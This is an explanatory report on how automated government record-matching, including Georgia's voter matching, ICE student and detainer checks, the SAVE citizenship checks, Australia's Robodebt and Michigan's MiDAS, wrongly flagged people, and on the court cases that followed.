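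Georgia's matching rule became the best known. The state put a voter registration application on hold if its details differed from driver's licence or Social Security records, even by a missing hyphen. Under a 2017 law, applicants had 26 months to resolve the discrepancy. In October 2018, a few weeks before the election for governor, the Associated Press reported that more than 53,000 applications were on hold. Nearly 70% came from Black applicants, although only about a third of Georgians are Black.

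Most people whose applications were on hold could still vote if they showed suitable photo identification at the polls. The legislature softened the rule in 2019, and most people with a mismatch now join the roll and show identification when they first vote. Applicants flagged as possible noncitizens must still prove their citizenship. In 2022 a federal judge upheld what remained of the system.

Georgia had the evidence to correct many of these errors itself. A clerk who compared the application in the county office with the licence record in the state database could often have seen that they differed by a hyphen or two transposed letters. But the 2017 law required applicants to correct the discrepancy, even if an election worker had caused it by mistyping the form.

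### Foreign students and the criminal-records database

In the spring of 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ran the names of foreign students through the National Crime Information Center, a database managed by the FBI. Andre Watson, a senior ICE official, described the operation to a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment*, 2025).

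Between 10 and 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, checked just under 1.3 million students in two to three weeks and got over 16,000 hits. Staff then compared records to confirm that each student was the person in the crime database, which cut the list to about 6,400. A later review found 23 more cases of mistaken identity, fewer than one in 250 of the names ICE had kept. ICE had done much of the checking itself, at least on identity.

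The larger problem was that even a correct match did not show that a person had committed a crime. The database covers minor infractions, dismissed charges, missing persons and victims of crime, according to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics. Watson agreed in court that not everyone in it had committed a crime. He said his staff had reviewed the hits case by case and sorted them by charge and outcome. It is unclear whether that review spared anyone.

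Police in Texas had stopped Akshar Patel, a student, for reckless driving. ICE included him in a list of 735 names it sent to the State Department at 4:58 p.m. on 1 April, even though his entry in the government's own file read "case dismissed". The State Department replied at 3:35 the next afternoon, and 15 minutes later a Homeland Security official instructed staff to terminate everyone on the list.

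The instruction concerned their records in SEVIS, the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System, which the government and universities use to track foreign students. The State Department also revoked the visas of over 3,000 of the 6,400 students, and the others' visas were no longer valid. Having an expired visa is not an offence, since a visa only allows someone to travel to the country. Patel's visa had expired, but he had the right to stay.

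Brad Banias, Patel's lawyer, represented about 125 of the affected students and told the judge, Ana Reyes, that he did not know of one who had received a warning. Patel said he had already disclosed the driving charge to the government at least twice. Students had to hire lawyers, although Reyes pointed out that ICE could have written to the universities and asked them to look into the hits.

The government argued that terminating a SEVIS record was a "red flag" for schools or other agencies to follow up and did not end anyone's legal status. Its lawyer accepted that Patel had been in the country lawfully throughout. The reason entered on his record was nevertheless failure to maintain status, and the lawyer conceded that this was the wrong option to choose from the drop-down menu. The government similarly argued that a SAVE flag only prompts someone else to check.

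Three of the four students in *Chen v. Noem* had been arrested and none had been convicted, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In May 2025, Judge Jeffrey White found that termination effectively ended a student's status, citing guidance from the Department of Homeland Security and universities.

By then, judges had ruled against the government in dozens of cases, and on 25 April it had told a court that ICE would restore the records, at least temporarily. "They got tired of losing," the lawyer Charles Kuck said in Michigan Public's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025).

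White's nationwide injunction barred officials from reversing the restoration of students' records. In August 2025, a federal appeals court kept that bar in place but allowed ICE to arrest students based on important new information unrelated to the terminations. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*, White also found that restoring the records retroactively could not undo the disruption to students' education and jobs.

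### Detention on the strength of a database

The 2025 terminations put students at risk of arrest, while *Gonzalez v. ICE*, a class action that began in 2013, concerned people already in jail. A detainer is ICE's request that a local jail hold someone for up to 48 hours after they would otherwise be released, so that immigration officers can take them into custody. ICE issued one for Gerardo Gonzalez while he was in police custody in Los Angeles. He is a US citizen, but an ICE database wrongly indicated that he was not, Immigration Impact reported. ICE cancelled the detainer within hours of his filing suit, which suggests the mistake was not hard to find once someone had a reason to look.

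ICE needs probable cause to detain a person for deportation, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person is deportable. In 2019 the district court decided that ICE's database searches could not provide probable cause on their own, because the information in them was too unreliable. The *Gonzalez Detainers Class Settlement Agreement* (2024) recounts that the court prohibited detainers based on databases alone for the people in one subclass. The court noted that ICE could readily have the paper file on a person's immigration history, which is more complete, sent by express mail. For many immigrants, then, the government already held better evidence than the search result. For a citizen like Gonzalez, the missing evidence might be a birth certificate.

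The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned that injunction in 2020. According to the part of the opinion that LexisNexis (2020) reproduced, the lower court had made a legal error and had failed to assess how much error the system of databases ICE relied on contained. The appeals court did not rule that the databases were accurate enough. As with SAVE, a list of known mistakes could not establish how often the system was wrong.

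In *Gerardo Gonzalez v. Ice*, the same court ruled for Gonzalez's side on other points. It let the class action continue because all the class members challenged the policy of issuing detainers based solely on electronic checks. It also held that the Constitution requires a neutral decision-maker to review probable cause promptly after someone is detained, usually within 48 hours. An ICE officer reading a search result would not count as neutral.

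The two sides settled, and a federal court approved the agreement in December 2024. For five years from 4 March 2025, ICE cannot issue the detainers that the agreement covers unless it first sets up a neutral review of probable cause. According to the National Immigrant Justice Center, until ICE sets up that review, the offices concerned may ask a jail to tell them when it will release someone, but may not ask it to hold that person longer.

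The settlement therefore leaves open how accurate a database must be. It requires a reviewer to check a database match before it leads to detention, so ICE has to justify the detention before the prisoner has to show that it is wrong. Enforcement still depends on somebody noticing a forbidden detainer, and Graber (2025), in *Gonzalez v. ICE Litigation Against ICE Detainers*, asks criminal defence lawyers to watch for them and report violations.

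## Flags from out-of-date citizenship records on US voter rolls

When SAVE flags a citizen, it has often matched the voter to the correct Social Security record, but the record still lists them as a noncitizen because nobody has updated it since they became a citizen.

Congress created SAVE in 1986 to check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for public benefits. According to the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), for nearly four decades SAVE searched mainly the department's immigration files. Users had to enter an immigration number, such as an alien registration number. People born in the United States rarely have one, so SAVE usually could not confirm that they were citizens.

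In March 2025 President Trump ordered the department to give election officials free access to systems for checking citizenship, and the Social Security Administration to open its records for those checks. The two agencies signed an agreement on 15 May and launched the expanded SAVE a week later. David Jennings, a senior official in the branch that runs SAVE, told election activists on a video call in June that his staff had tested the system and released it to users in two weeks, and that he was "kind of proud of it", according to a recording that ProPublica and The Texas Tribune obtained.

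### How a check works

Judge Sparkle Sooknanan, in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), pieced the process together from the government's own documents.

1. An election official fills in a spreadsheet with each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number, and uploads it to SAVE.
2. SAVE passes the data to the Social Security Administration, which looks for each voter in its master file. The agency reports whether the number, name and date of birth match, and whether the person has died. It also sends a citizenship code: A for a US citizen, B for a foreigner allowed to work, and other letters for groups such as foreign students. Some records have no code.
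3. If the code suggests that the voter may not be a citizen, SAVE needs an immigration number to look further. The state may have supplied one, or Social Security may have one on file. With that number, SAVE automatically searches other federal systems, 16 of them by the Department of Justice's count.
4. If those systems do not confirm citizenship either, an analyst reviews the case by hand and may consult paper files.

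Many checks stop before the last two steps.

| Result from Social Security | Immigration number available? | What SAVE does |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Not needed | Reports that the voter is a citizen |
| Possible noncitizen | Yes | Searches the other systems, then refers unresolved cases to an analyst |
| Possible noncitizen | No | Stops and asks the state for an immigration number |
| No clear match | Not used | Stops and asks for a full Social Security number or other details |

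Much of the trouble comes from the third row, where voters are under suspicion because of a single code in a Social Security file. Neither a check of the other databases nor a review by the analyst can clear them unless somebody finds the missing number, which states rarely have.

Under the department's standard agreement, states must contact the voter and obtain proof of citizenship whenever SAVE gives any response other than "U.S. citizen". The same rule applies whether an analyst has examined the voter's file or the check stopped because a number was missing.

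### Why a naturalised citizen can still appear as a noncitizen

Elena, a hypothetical voter, moved to Texas with a green card in 1999. When she applied for a Social Security number to work, the Social Security Administration correctly recorded her as a noncitizen with permission to work. She became a citizen in 2010, and Homeland Security has a record of that, but Social Security doesn't because she never reported the change.

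She had no duty to tell Social Security that her citizenship had changed. People need not report a change until they ask for a replacement card or claim a benefit, and the change may make no difference to what they can claim. The agency described its citizenship data as accurate for its own programmes but possibly out of date if used later for something else. Homeland Security also warned, in internal privacy reviews from July and September 2025, that inaccuracies in the Social Security data could produce "incomplete or false results".

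When Texas uploads its voter roll, Elena's name, date of birth and last four Social Security digits all match, and the code comes back as B. If Social Security also has her alien registration number, SAVE can use it to search the immigration files, where it should find her naturalization. If not, the check stops and her county may write to her. Her naturalization certificate shows the number SAVE needs, but if she can find the certificate, she can send in a copy instead.

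The government therefore asks Elena for proof of citizenship that it already holds. An official at US Citizenship and Immigration Services acknowledged this in an email to Missouri in the winter of 2025–26, explaining that some of the most accurate citizenship information was in the department's own records, but SAVE could not search it without an identifier that staff could not always locate. The official added that improvements might take until March.

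Missouri asked why SAVE had classed a voter as a noncitizen in October and as a citizen in a later search. The department had gained access to passport data between the two searches, while nothing about the voter had changed. Passport data are more up to date for some people born abroad, but they can't confirm citizenship for naturalised people who have never applied for a passport.

People who try to correct their Social Security record in advance do not always succeed. A Virginia voter identified in court papers as J. Doe 6 got a Social Security number before naturalising and tried to update the record before the November 2025 elections, but it still listed the voter as a noncitizen.

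Texas had already met this problem in 2019, when state officials used driver's licence records to look for noncitizens. Many of the records dated from before the voter's naturalisation, and the officials abandoned the effort when it became clear that they had misidentified thousands of citizens. The state's election code now bars flags based on old licence documents, but a similar rule for SAVE would be hard to apply. According to Sooknanan's list, the fields that Social Security returns do not include the date when the agency recorded the citizenship code, so a county clerk cannot tell whether a B code was recorded last year or in 1999.

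### What Texas and Missouri did with the flags

Texas announced on 20 October 2025, during early voting for state and local elections, that it had flagged 2,724 voters as potential noncitizens. The secretary of state's office left it to the counties to investigate each voter and send a notice to anyone whose citizenship they could not confirm. Voters who were sent a notice had 30 days to prove they were citizens.

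Many county officials did not know how to investigate the flags. Christopher Davis, who runs voter registration in Travis County, found out that the county had 97 flagged voters before anyone from the state had contacted him. An official in a county near Houston learned that state staff had been told not to mention the lists yet because the counties were busy with voting. Some counties waited for guidance, while others sent letters immediately.

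What happened to flagged Texans who didn't respond also depended partly on where they lived. Denton County removed voters who missed the deadline, as the state had instructed. Dee Wilcher, a clerk in Anderson County in East Texas, said, "I give them many chances; I don't just expire them right away."

A few counties asked the state's licensing department whether it already had proof of citizenship for the people flagged. In Potter County, in the Texas Panhandle, this quickly cleared three of the nine people on the list. In neighbouring Randall County, the department helped officials find that one in five flagged voters had a US passport. The state did not make the same check until months later. A spokesperson for the secretary of state's office said the office was not an investigative agency.

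Sworn statements from four naturalised Texans whom SAVE had flagged show the effects of that delay. Two sent in proof of citizenship and stayed on the roll, but the other two lost their registrations. One of them, identified as B. Doe, did not know she had lost hers. She had to call election officials several times to find out why and how to get it back, and then had to submit a new registration form.

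Missouri began more cautiously, checking only about 6,000 voters whom it already had some reason to doubt, and had its results by October. In early November, federal officials told Missouri and four other states that some of the people SAVE had flagged were citizens, and sent amended results. Missouri used the updated data to prepare lists for its counties. It then told local officials to bar everyone on the lists from voting while the state checked them.

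The 691 names on St. Louis County's list were those left after one round of corrections. Clerks across the state quickly found more mistakes. On a group call, they described recognising neighbours, colleagues and people they had helped register at naturalization ceremonies among the flagged names. In the city of St. Louis, which has a separate election board, officials followed their lawyer's advice and did not change anyone's eligibility. In December, some 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the Missouri House, arguing that there were better ways to keep noncitizens off the rolls.

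In January 2026 the state sent out revised lists and told the counties to restore the voters who were no longer on them. St. Louis County's list fell to 133 names and Boone County's fell from 74 to 33. The secretary of state's office did not explain the reductions, but the new passport data probably account for many of them. The office planned to finish its review before writing to anyone still on the lists, who would then have 90 days to prove their citizenship.

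In Texas, wrongly flagged citizens kept the right to vote at first, but they had to produce documents within a month to be sure of keeping it. In Missouri, they could lose that right immediately, for about two months, though many got it back without doing anything. Fewer citizens would have had either problem if Texas had checked its own files first or Missouri had waited for its own review.

Missouri's practice of barring flagged voters before verifying the flags is harder to defend. Even a temporary bar takes away a person's vote if an election is held before it is lifted. When reporters asked Denny Hoskins, the secretary of state, whether acting before verification was a problem, he called that a "good point". The state's legal authority was also unclear. A spokesperson said that Missouri law lets officials change a voter's status during an investigation, but the provisions she cited do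 not directly address citizenship.

### Who answers for a wrong flag

Federal officials say that SAVE provides information and that states decide what to do with it. Brian Broderick, who leads the division that runs the system, acknowledged that it cannot always find the latest citizenship information for people born abroad. He told ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that when SAVE can't confirm someone's citizenship, the state has to decide whether that person belongs on the roll. The Department of Justice made the same argument in court, saying that SAVE disqualifies nobody, so any harm to a voter comes from the state. Texas argued that it never cancelled a registration based on a SAVE response alone, because additional verification came first.

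The same SAVE response can lead to a quick check of licence records in one county and a cancelled registration in another, and the federal government does not control which. But its standard agreement directs the state to ask the voter for proof of citizenship first. For many voters, the additional verification that Texas described was this request for proof.

The voter can end up as the only person left to check whether a flag is correct. Homeland Security leaves the decision to the states, the Texas secretary of state's office says it does not investigate, and many counties have neither the records nor the guidance to do so.

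The flag can also sound more certain by the time it reaches the voter. Although the Justice Department says SAVE never identifies anyone as a noncitizen, the notice B. Doe received said that SAVE records showed she was not a citizen. After a manual review, however, SAVE itself may report that someone is a "Lawful Permanent Resident", a status that no citizen has.

The system did find people who should not have been registered, such as 14 in Denton County whose forms said they were not citizens. The election office had made those errors itself, and a clerk could have found them by rereading the forms. Other Texans told clerks that they had misunderstood the eligibility questions when applying for a driver's licence. Catching such errors early helps the noncitizen as well as the state, because voting could expose the person to prosecution.

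Benefit programmes divide the work in a similar way. In August 2025 the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, began sending states lists of enrollees whose citizenship or immigration status it could not confirm through federal databases, including SAVE. The states then had to review those cases. A Medicaid flag is even weaker evidence of ineligibility than a voting flag, because some noncitizens are entitled to Medicaid, while none may vote in federal elections. If a state establishes that an enrollee is a noncitizen, it still has to find out the person's immigration status.

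### League of Women Voters v. Department of Homeland Security

The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan civic organisation, sued over the expanded SAVE in September 2025 with several of its state branches and a privacy group. In November Judge Sooknanan refused to suspend the system because the plaintiffs had not yet shown that it would cause irreparable harm. By then Texas was sending out its notices, and some League members soon lost their registrations.

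On 22 June 2026 Sooknanan ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial and set the expanded system aside. She found three main violations:

- **The Social Security Act** makes Social Security numbers and related records confidential if the government obtains or maintains them under a law passed since October 1990. The expanded SAVE disclosed such records, and in her view the government had not seriously argued otherwise.
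- **The Privacy Act** of 1974 generally forbids an agency to share a person's records without consent. An exception allows a "routine use" that is compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the information. Social Security had collected citizenship data to decide who could work and claim benefits, and Sooknanan found that checking voters was not compatible with this. The Act also requires 30 days' public notice of a new use. The agencies published their notices in October and November 2025, more than five months after the launch.
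- **The Administrative Procedure Act** requires agencies to give reasons for a change of policy and to consider who may have relied on the old one. The government had not considered people who gave Social Security their details, or left them out of date, without knowing that election officials would one day use them.

The last point comes closest to explaining Elena's situation. Her old Social Security record was harmless while the agency used it only for its own purposes. The government then began using it for something else without telling her, so she had no reason to correct it.

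The plaintiffs also claimed that the government had broken the Privacy Act's requirement to keep accurate records. Sooknanan wrote that the violation was evident, but she based her decision on other grounds, which would have applied even if SAVE had been perfectly accurate.

The government's main defence was a section of a 1996 immigration law that, notwithstanding any other law, bars any government entity or official from prohibiting or restricting another from exchanging information about a person's citizenship or immigration status with what is now Homeland Security. The section also requires the department to answer when a state asks about someone's status. Sooknanan read the first part as a ban on obstruction that does not itself permit anyone to share records. She pointed out that the same law set up a trial scheme for checking employees' Social Security numbers and strictly limited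 what the agency could disclose. Congress would hardly have set those limits if another section already allowed the agency to share everything.

The decision caused some confusion because the government had settled a separate lawsuit in November 2025 by promising Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio that SAVE would keep bulk searches and searches by Social Security number. In July 2026 a federal judge in Florida ordered the government to honour that promise. The department restored certain features for those four states, and for part of that summer no other state could use them.

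On 4 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one not to suspend Sooknanan's ruling during the appeal, largely for procedural reasons. The government argued that SAVE complied with the Social Security Act's confidentiality rule only after it had lost, and the majority declined to excuse this at such an early stage.

Three weeks later, the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) let the government use the expanded SAVE again. The vote was six to three, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026).

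The majority thought the 1996 law probably overrode the privacy statutes. Otherwise, it reasoned, an official who received a request from Homeland Security could violate the Privacy Act by answering and the 1996 law by refusing. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing for the three dissenters, answered that the 1996 law restricts entities and officials, not other statutes, so it does not override a statute that forbids disclosure. The majority called that distinction illusory because a statute takes effect only when somebody invokes it to refuse a request.

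The phrase "notwithstanding any other provision" strongly supports the majority's reading. But that reading also means that a short section on cooperation with immigration officials implicitly displaced detailed privacy rules, and it makes the limits on the employee checks hard to explain.

The majority also found that the government would suffer irreparable harm if it could not use the programme it believed was best suited to answering the states' requests. Justice Jackson objected that the majority had left out the harm that using the programme could cause, including the risk that states would cancel the registrations of recently naturalised citizens or make them prove their citizenship before voting, as MPR News reported.

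The three courts agreed that having to correct a record or prove citizenship can injure a voter. The government had argued that the League's members had no right to sue, partly because they could correct their records. Sooknanan replied that the phone calls, time and postage this required were themselves injuries. The D.C. Circuit held that a voter who must prove citizenship to stay registered has suffered an injury the law recognises, and that states would predictably demand such proof when SAVE failed to confirm someone's status. The Supreme Court granted the government a stay, but accepted that a naturalised citizen in Louisiana with an out-of-date Social Security record probably had the right to sue, because she would probably have had to provide extra proof of citizenship.

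Under the Supreme Court's order, the stay lasts until the D.C. Circuit has decided the appeal and the justices have dealt with any request to review that decision.

### The ban on late removals

The stay came 39 days before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, within the period when federal law restricts what states can do with a list of flagged voters. Under the National Voter Registration Act of 1993, a state must finish any programme for systematically removing ineligible voters at least 90 days before a federal election. *A federal law bans late voter roll purges* (Lo, 2026) reports that the rule covers 44 states and Washington, DC. In 2026 this 90-day "quiet period" began on 5 August.

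Congress wanted eligible voters wrongly targeted in a purge to have time to correct the mistake. A Texas voter who receives a notice 90 days before an election has 30 days to answer. If she is away and loses her registration, she still has about 60 days to discover and fix the problem. If the notice arrives 35 days before the election, she may lose her registration in the final week and learn of it at the polling station. Officials also need time, as the six weeks Texas spent on its licence check suggest.

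During the quiet period, states can still remove voters who have died or asked to be removed and, in many places, those who have lost the vote through a criminal conviction or mental incapacity. They can also decide individual cases. The Supreme Court relied on this in September, when the majority objected that Sooknanan's order prevented the government from using SAVE for "individualized inquiries" before the midterms.

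On the first day of the quiet period in 2024, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered daily updates to the voter roll to remove people who could not verify their citizenship to the state's motor vehicles department. Federal judges found that the programme was probably an unlawful systematic removal, and it removed some eligible voters. Less than a week before the election, the Supreme Court allowed it to continue without giving reasons. Virginia settled the case in 2026, and a new governor, Abigail Spanberger, ordered officials to complete any removal programme 90 days before a federal election.

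The justices did not explain their order, so it was unclear whether they had accepted Virginia's reading of the law or had some other reason, such as reluctance to change the rules so close to an election. Dan Tokaji, dean of the University of Wisconsin Law School, told Lo that the order suggested voters whom a state unlawfully removed during the quiet period might have no remedy in federal court.

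### RNC v. Mi Familia Vota

The full question is now before the Supreme Court in *Republican National Committee v. Mi Familia Vota*, which concerns two Arizona laws from 2022. One requires people to provide evidence of citizenship when they register, and the other requires officials to check the voter roll monthly and remove people they find ineligible. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the Republican side in 2025. It also found that naturalised voters could challenge the use of SAVE, because the system might lack up-to-date naturalisation records.

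Republican officials make two arguments about the quiet period, both of which Virginia had used. The first is that the ban does not protect noncitizens. The Act restricts programmes that remove "ineligible voters" from the lists of eligible voters. They read that phrase as covering people who once qualified and no longer do, such as those who have moved away, but not noncitizens, who never qualified. Supporters can add that it would be strange for Congress to make a state keep someone on the roll for three months who never had a right to be there.

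A state starts with a list of people flagged as possible noncitizens, and some of them are citizens. An exception for noncitizens would in practice apply to everyone SAVE flags, including Elena, and would take away her extra time on the assumption that the flag is right. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument for this exception, as did another appeals court in a 2014 case about Florida's earlier attempt to find noncitizens with SAVE.

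The second argument, that the removals are individual decisions and therefore not "systematic", depends more on the facts. If a neighbour's complaint leads a clerk to look into one voter, the inquiry is plainly individual. If a state uploads its whole roll, receives a list and sends everyone on it the same letter, the process looks systematic, even though a clerk cancels each registration separately. Cases in between are harder, such as when a clerk takes a name from a bulk search but examines the person's registration form, licence file and naturalisation record before deciding. That review is much closer to an individual inquiry, and it would also catch many of the errors that the 90-day rule exists to give voters time to fix.

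The challengers say that Congress meant to protect voters when a mistake would do the most damage. Danielle Lang of the Campaign Legal Center, who argued their case on 8 December 2026, said afterwards that removing eligible citizens by mistake "would be most dangerous" in the weeks before an election (Gooding, 2026, *Amy Coney Barrett, Brett Kavanaugh Press Lawyer on GOP-Backed Voter Roll Purge*).

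Reporters had different impressions of the hearing. Gooding wrote that Justices Barrett and Kavanaugh, two of the Court's conservatives, had pressed the Republican committee's lawyer in ways that cast doubt on parts of the argument. News From The States' *Key US Supreme Court justices seem sympathetic to GOP arguments* (2026) reported that the conservative justices appeared open to siding with the party. Both accounts can be true, since judges often put the hardest questions to the side they are inclined to support. The Court is not expected to rule until 2027.

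## Flags from income and travel data in welfare systems

SAVE flags many citizens because a record about them is out of date. A welfare agency can also flag someone wrongly when every record is accurate, if it infers something the records do not show. A tax office may know what a woman earned in a year but not which weeks she earned it in. An airline may correctly report that a family booked a flight abroad, but the booking does not show whether they boarded or when they came home.

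Authorities in Australia, Michigan and the United Kingdom have stopped or reclaimed benefits because of inferences from income or travel data. They left claimants to disprove these inferences, often with facts that an employer or the government's own files could have supplied.

### How averaging creates a debt

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through a service called Centrelink, compared the earnings recipients had reported with those their employers had reported to the tax office. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, because the law based each payment on that fortnight's earnings. But employers reported a total for a period of employment, and they did not have to state that period more precisely than the financial year.

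The department compared the figures by dividing the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging. According to Justice Murphy (2021) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, when the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system sent the person a letter asking them to confirm or update their income by a set date. If they did not explain the difference, the system raised a debt on the assumption that they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

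Mia, an invented recipient, earned A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year. She then lost her job, claimed benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reported no earnings. Her employer correctly reported A$20,800 for the year, which averages A$800 a fortnight. In this example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, the first A$100 of earnings does not affect it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

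| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$1,600 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$800 | A$800 |
| Benefit due on actual income | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | A$150 | A$150 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$350 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to A$4,550, and the department could add a 10% penalty, even though Mia owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income by A$800 in the fortnights when she was working, but this does not reduce the apparent debt because she was not claiming benefit then.

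Averaging sometimes works in the recipient's favour. Under the same rules, someone who earns A$200 every second fortnight should lose A$50 of benefit in each fortnight they work, but an average of A$100 a fortnight would not reduce the benefit at all. The large false debts fall on people who move between a full wage and no wage, as many unemployed people do. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme's data for a later public inquiry, wrote on Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time hours were unlikely to have steady earnings throughout the year. Averaging was a particular problem for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

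### Who had to find the payslips

The government had reasonable grounds for checking tax records, since some recipients did under-report their earnings. The department had for years compared tax records with the earnings recipients reported, but it followed up only about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. Robodebt was meant to deal with the rest, starting with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. It was part of a budget package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

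The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, thought this reasoning flawed from the outset, because a discrepancy does not necessarily mean an overpayment and the 20,000 files a year had probably already yielded most of the money. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), a legal blog post that reproduces the overview of the commission's report, also explains that compliance officers used to do the checking. An officer checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide more specific information about the payments. In Mia's case, one answer from the employer would have shown that she stopped work halfway through the year.

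Under Robodebt, recipients had to produce that evidence themselves, for periods up to five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some recipients did not want a former boss to know that they had claimed benefits. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

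Many people never responded. Some former recipients had moved or no longer checked the online account where the department sent its notices. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have predicted that most debts in the automated version would be based on averaging. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the online scheme, had such debts.

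Even a truthful reply could produce a debt. The letter told recipients to confirm the employer's name and the amount earned. If Mia confirmed that she had earned A$20,800 that year, the system would average it over the whole year without any on-screen warning.

The commission found the scheme unlawful as well as unfair. Entitlement depended on actual fortnightly income, and lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials told ministers in early 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal sent to Cabinet soon afterwards said no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. Separately, the penalty required evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income. An average cannot provide that evidence, and the commission found no sign that anybody had considered this.

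The department had given recipients the burden of producing evidence and made a debt the default outcome. This could be lawful only if the department already had enough evidence to establish the debt when nobody replied. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told the department that it did not have enough, because averaged tax data could not support a finding of debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over the same period.

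The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, including a clear route to review, plain explanations on departmental websites and publication of the business rules so that independent experts could examine them. It also asked the government to restore a six-year limit on recovering social security debts through the courts, which would at least stop an agency from demanding payslips from a decade ago.

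### Amato, Prygodicz and the compensation

People who appealed often won, but their wins did little to help others. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. The department corrected those debts but kept using averaging on other people. It did not appeal to a higher tier or a court, where a ruling might have settled the question. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so other recipients could not easily find out about them.

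Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In *Masterton*, the department recalculated the debt using other evidence and reduced it to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In *Amato v The Commonwealth of Australia*, the government consented on 27 November 2019 to a declaration that the debt was invalid because the information before the decision-maker could not establish that the recipient owed the money.

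A class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia*, had begun eight days earlier, the day the government announced it would stop raising debts solely from averaged tax data. According to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, the lead applicant, Katherine Prygodicz, had twice faced demands over a debt of more than A$14,000. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to refund that money and cancel the unpaid debts.

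Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" and approved a further settlement of A$112 million in June 2021. The court also declared that a debt was invalid if officials had relied solely on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person's earnings were constant.

The scheme did uncover some real overpayments once someone had produced evidence of actual earnings. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class got no money from the 2021 settlement, largely because the department had calculated their debts from payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied. Murphy thought their claims for refunds would probably fail. The Royal Commission questioned how many of the overpayments were large enough to cover the cost of recovering them.

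In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were, and that they at least disregarded the risk of harm.

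On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of the original A$112 million. Beach (2026) explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that A$475 million of the new settlement is for compensation, and that the company that helped fund the litigation receives A$35 million of that compensation. The rest of the settlement covers legal costs and running the payment scheme.

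People can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss if the government collected a debt from them based on averaged income, because government records show what it collected. Some others can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them loss. Those with larger claims can ask for an individual assessment, which requires evidence but could pay much more, including up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. People whose debts were based from the start on documents they had supplied still receive nothing.

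People had to register to take part, and about 125,000 did. The court expected the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

### From a discrepancy to a finding of fraud in Michigan

Michigan had used a similar calculation in its unemployment insurance programme since 2013. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, compared claimants' weekly reports with their employers' quarterly wage reports.

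Suppose a warehouse worker earns US$1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims unemployment benefit for the other seven. The employer correctly reports wages of US$6,000. Averaging that over all 13 weeks attributes about US$462 to each week, including the seven for which the worker correctly reported no earnings.

A discrepancy like this could lead to a debt and a 10% penalty in Australia, and to a finding of fraud in Michigan. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) explained that when MiDAS received conflicting information about an important fact, its programming allowed it to stop payments, establish an overpayment and add fraud penalties. The system also sent the claimant a questionnaire asking about the conflict and whether any misrepresentation was intentional. A federal appeals court wrote in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) that claimants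 had ten days to answer, after which MiDAS could find fraud by default.

A claimant then had 30 days to contest the finding. After that, Michigan Public (2016) reported, the state could take wages or tax refunds worth up to four times the alleged fraud. State auditors found that many people had never received notice of the accusation. Only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld.

The agency needed to resolve conflicting reports and was short of staff time. A consultant's report in September 2014 found that older cases took up a third of its workload, according to Government Technology. Automation could deal with such cases without waiting for an investigator. But in the example, the agency could have asked the employer for the missing fact, the worker's last day. Instead, the claimant had to explain the discrepancy, perhaps by finding old pay stubs or a dismissal letter. MiDAS reopened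 cases from as far back as 2007, so some of those documents would have been years old.

### How often MiDAS was wrong

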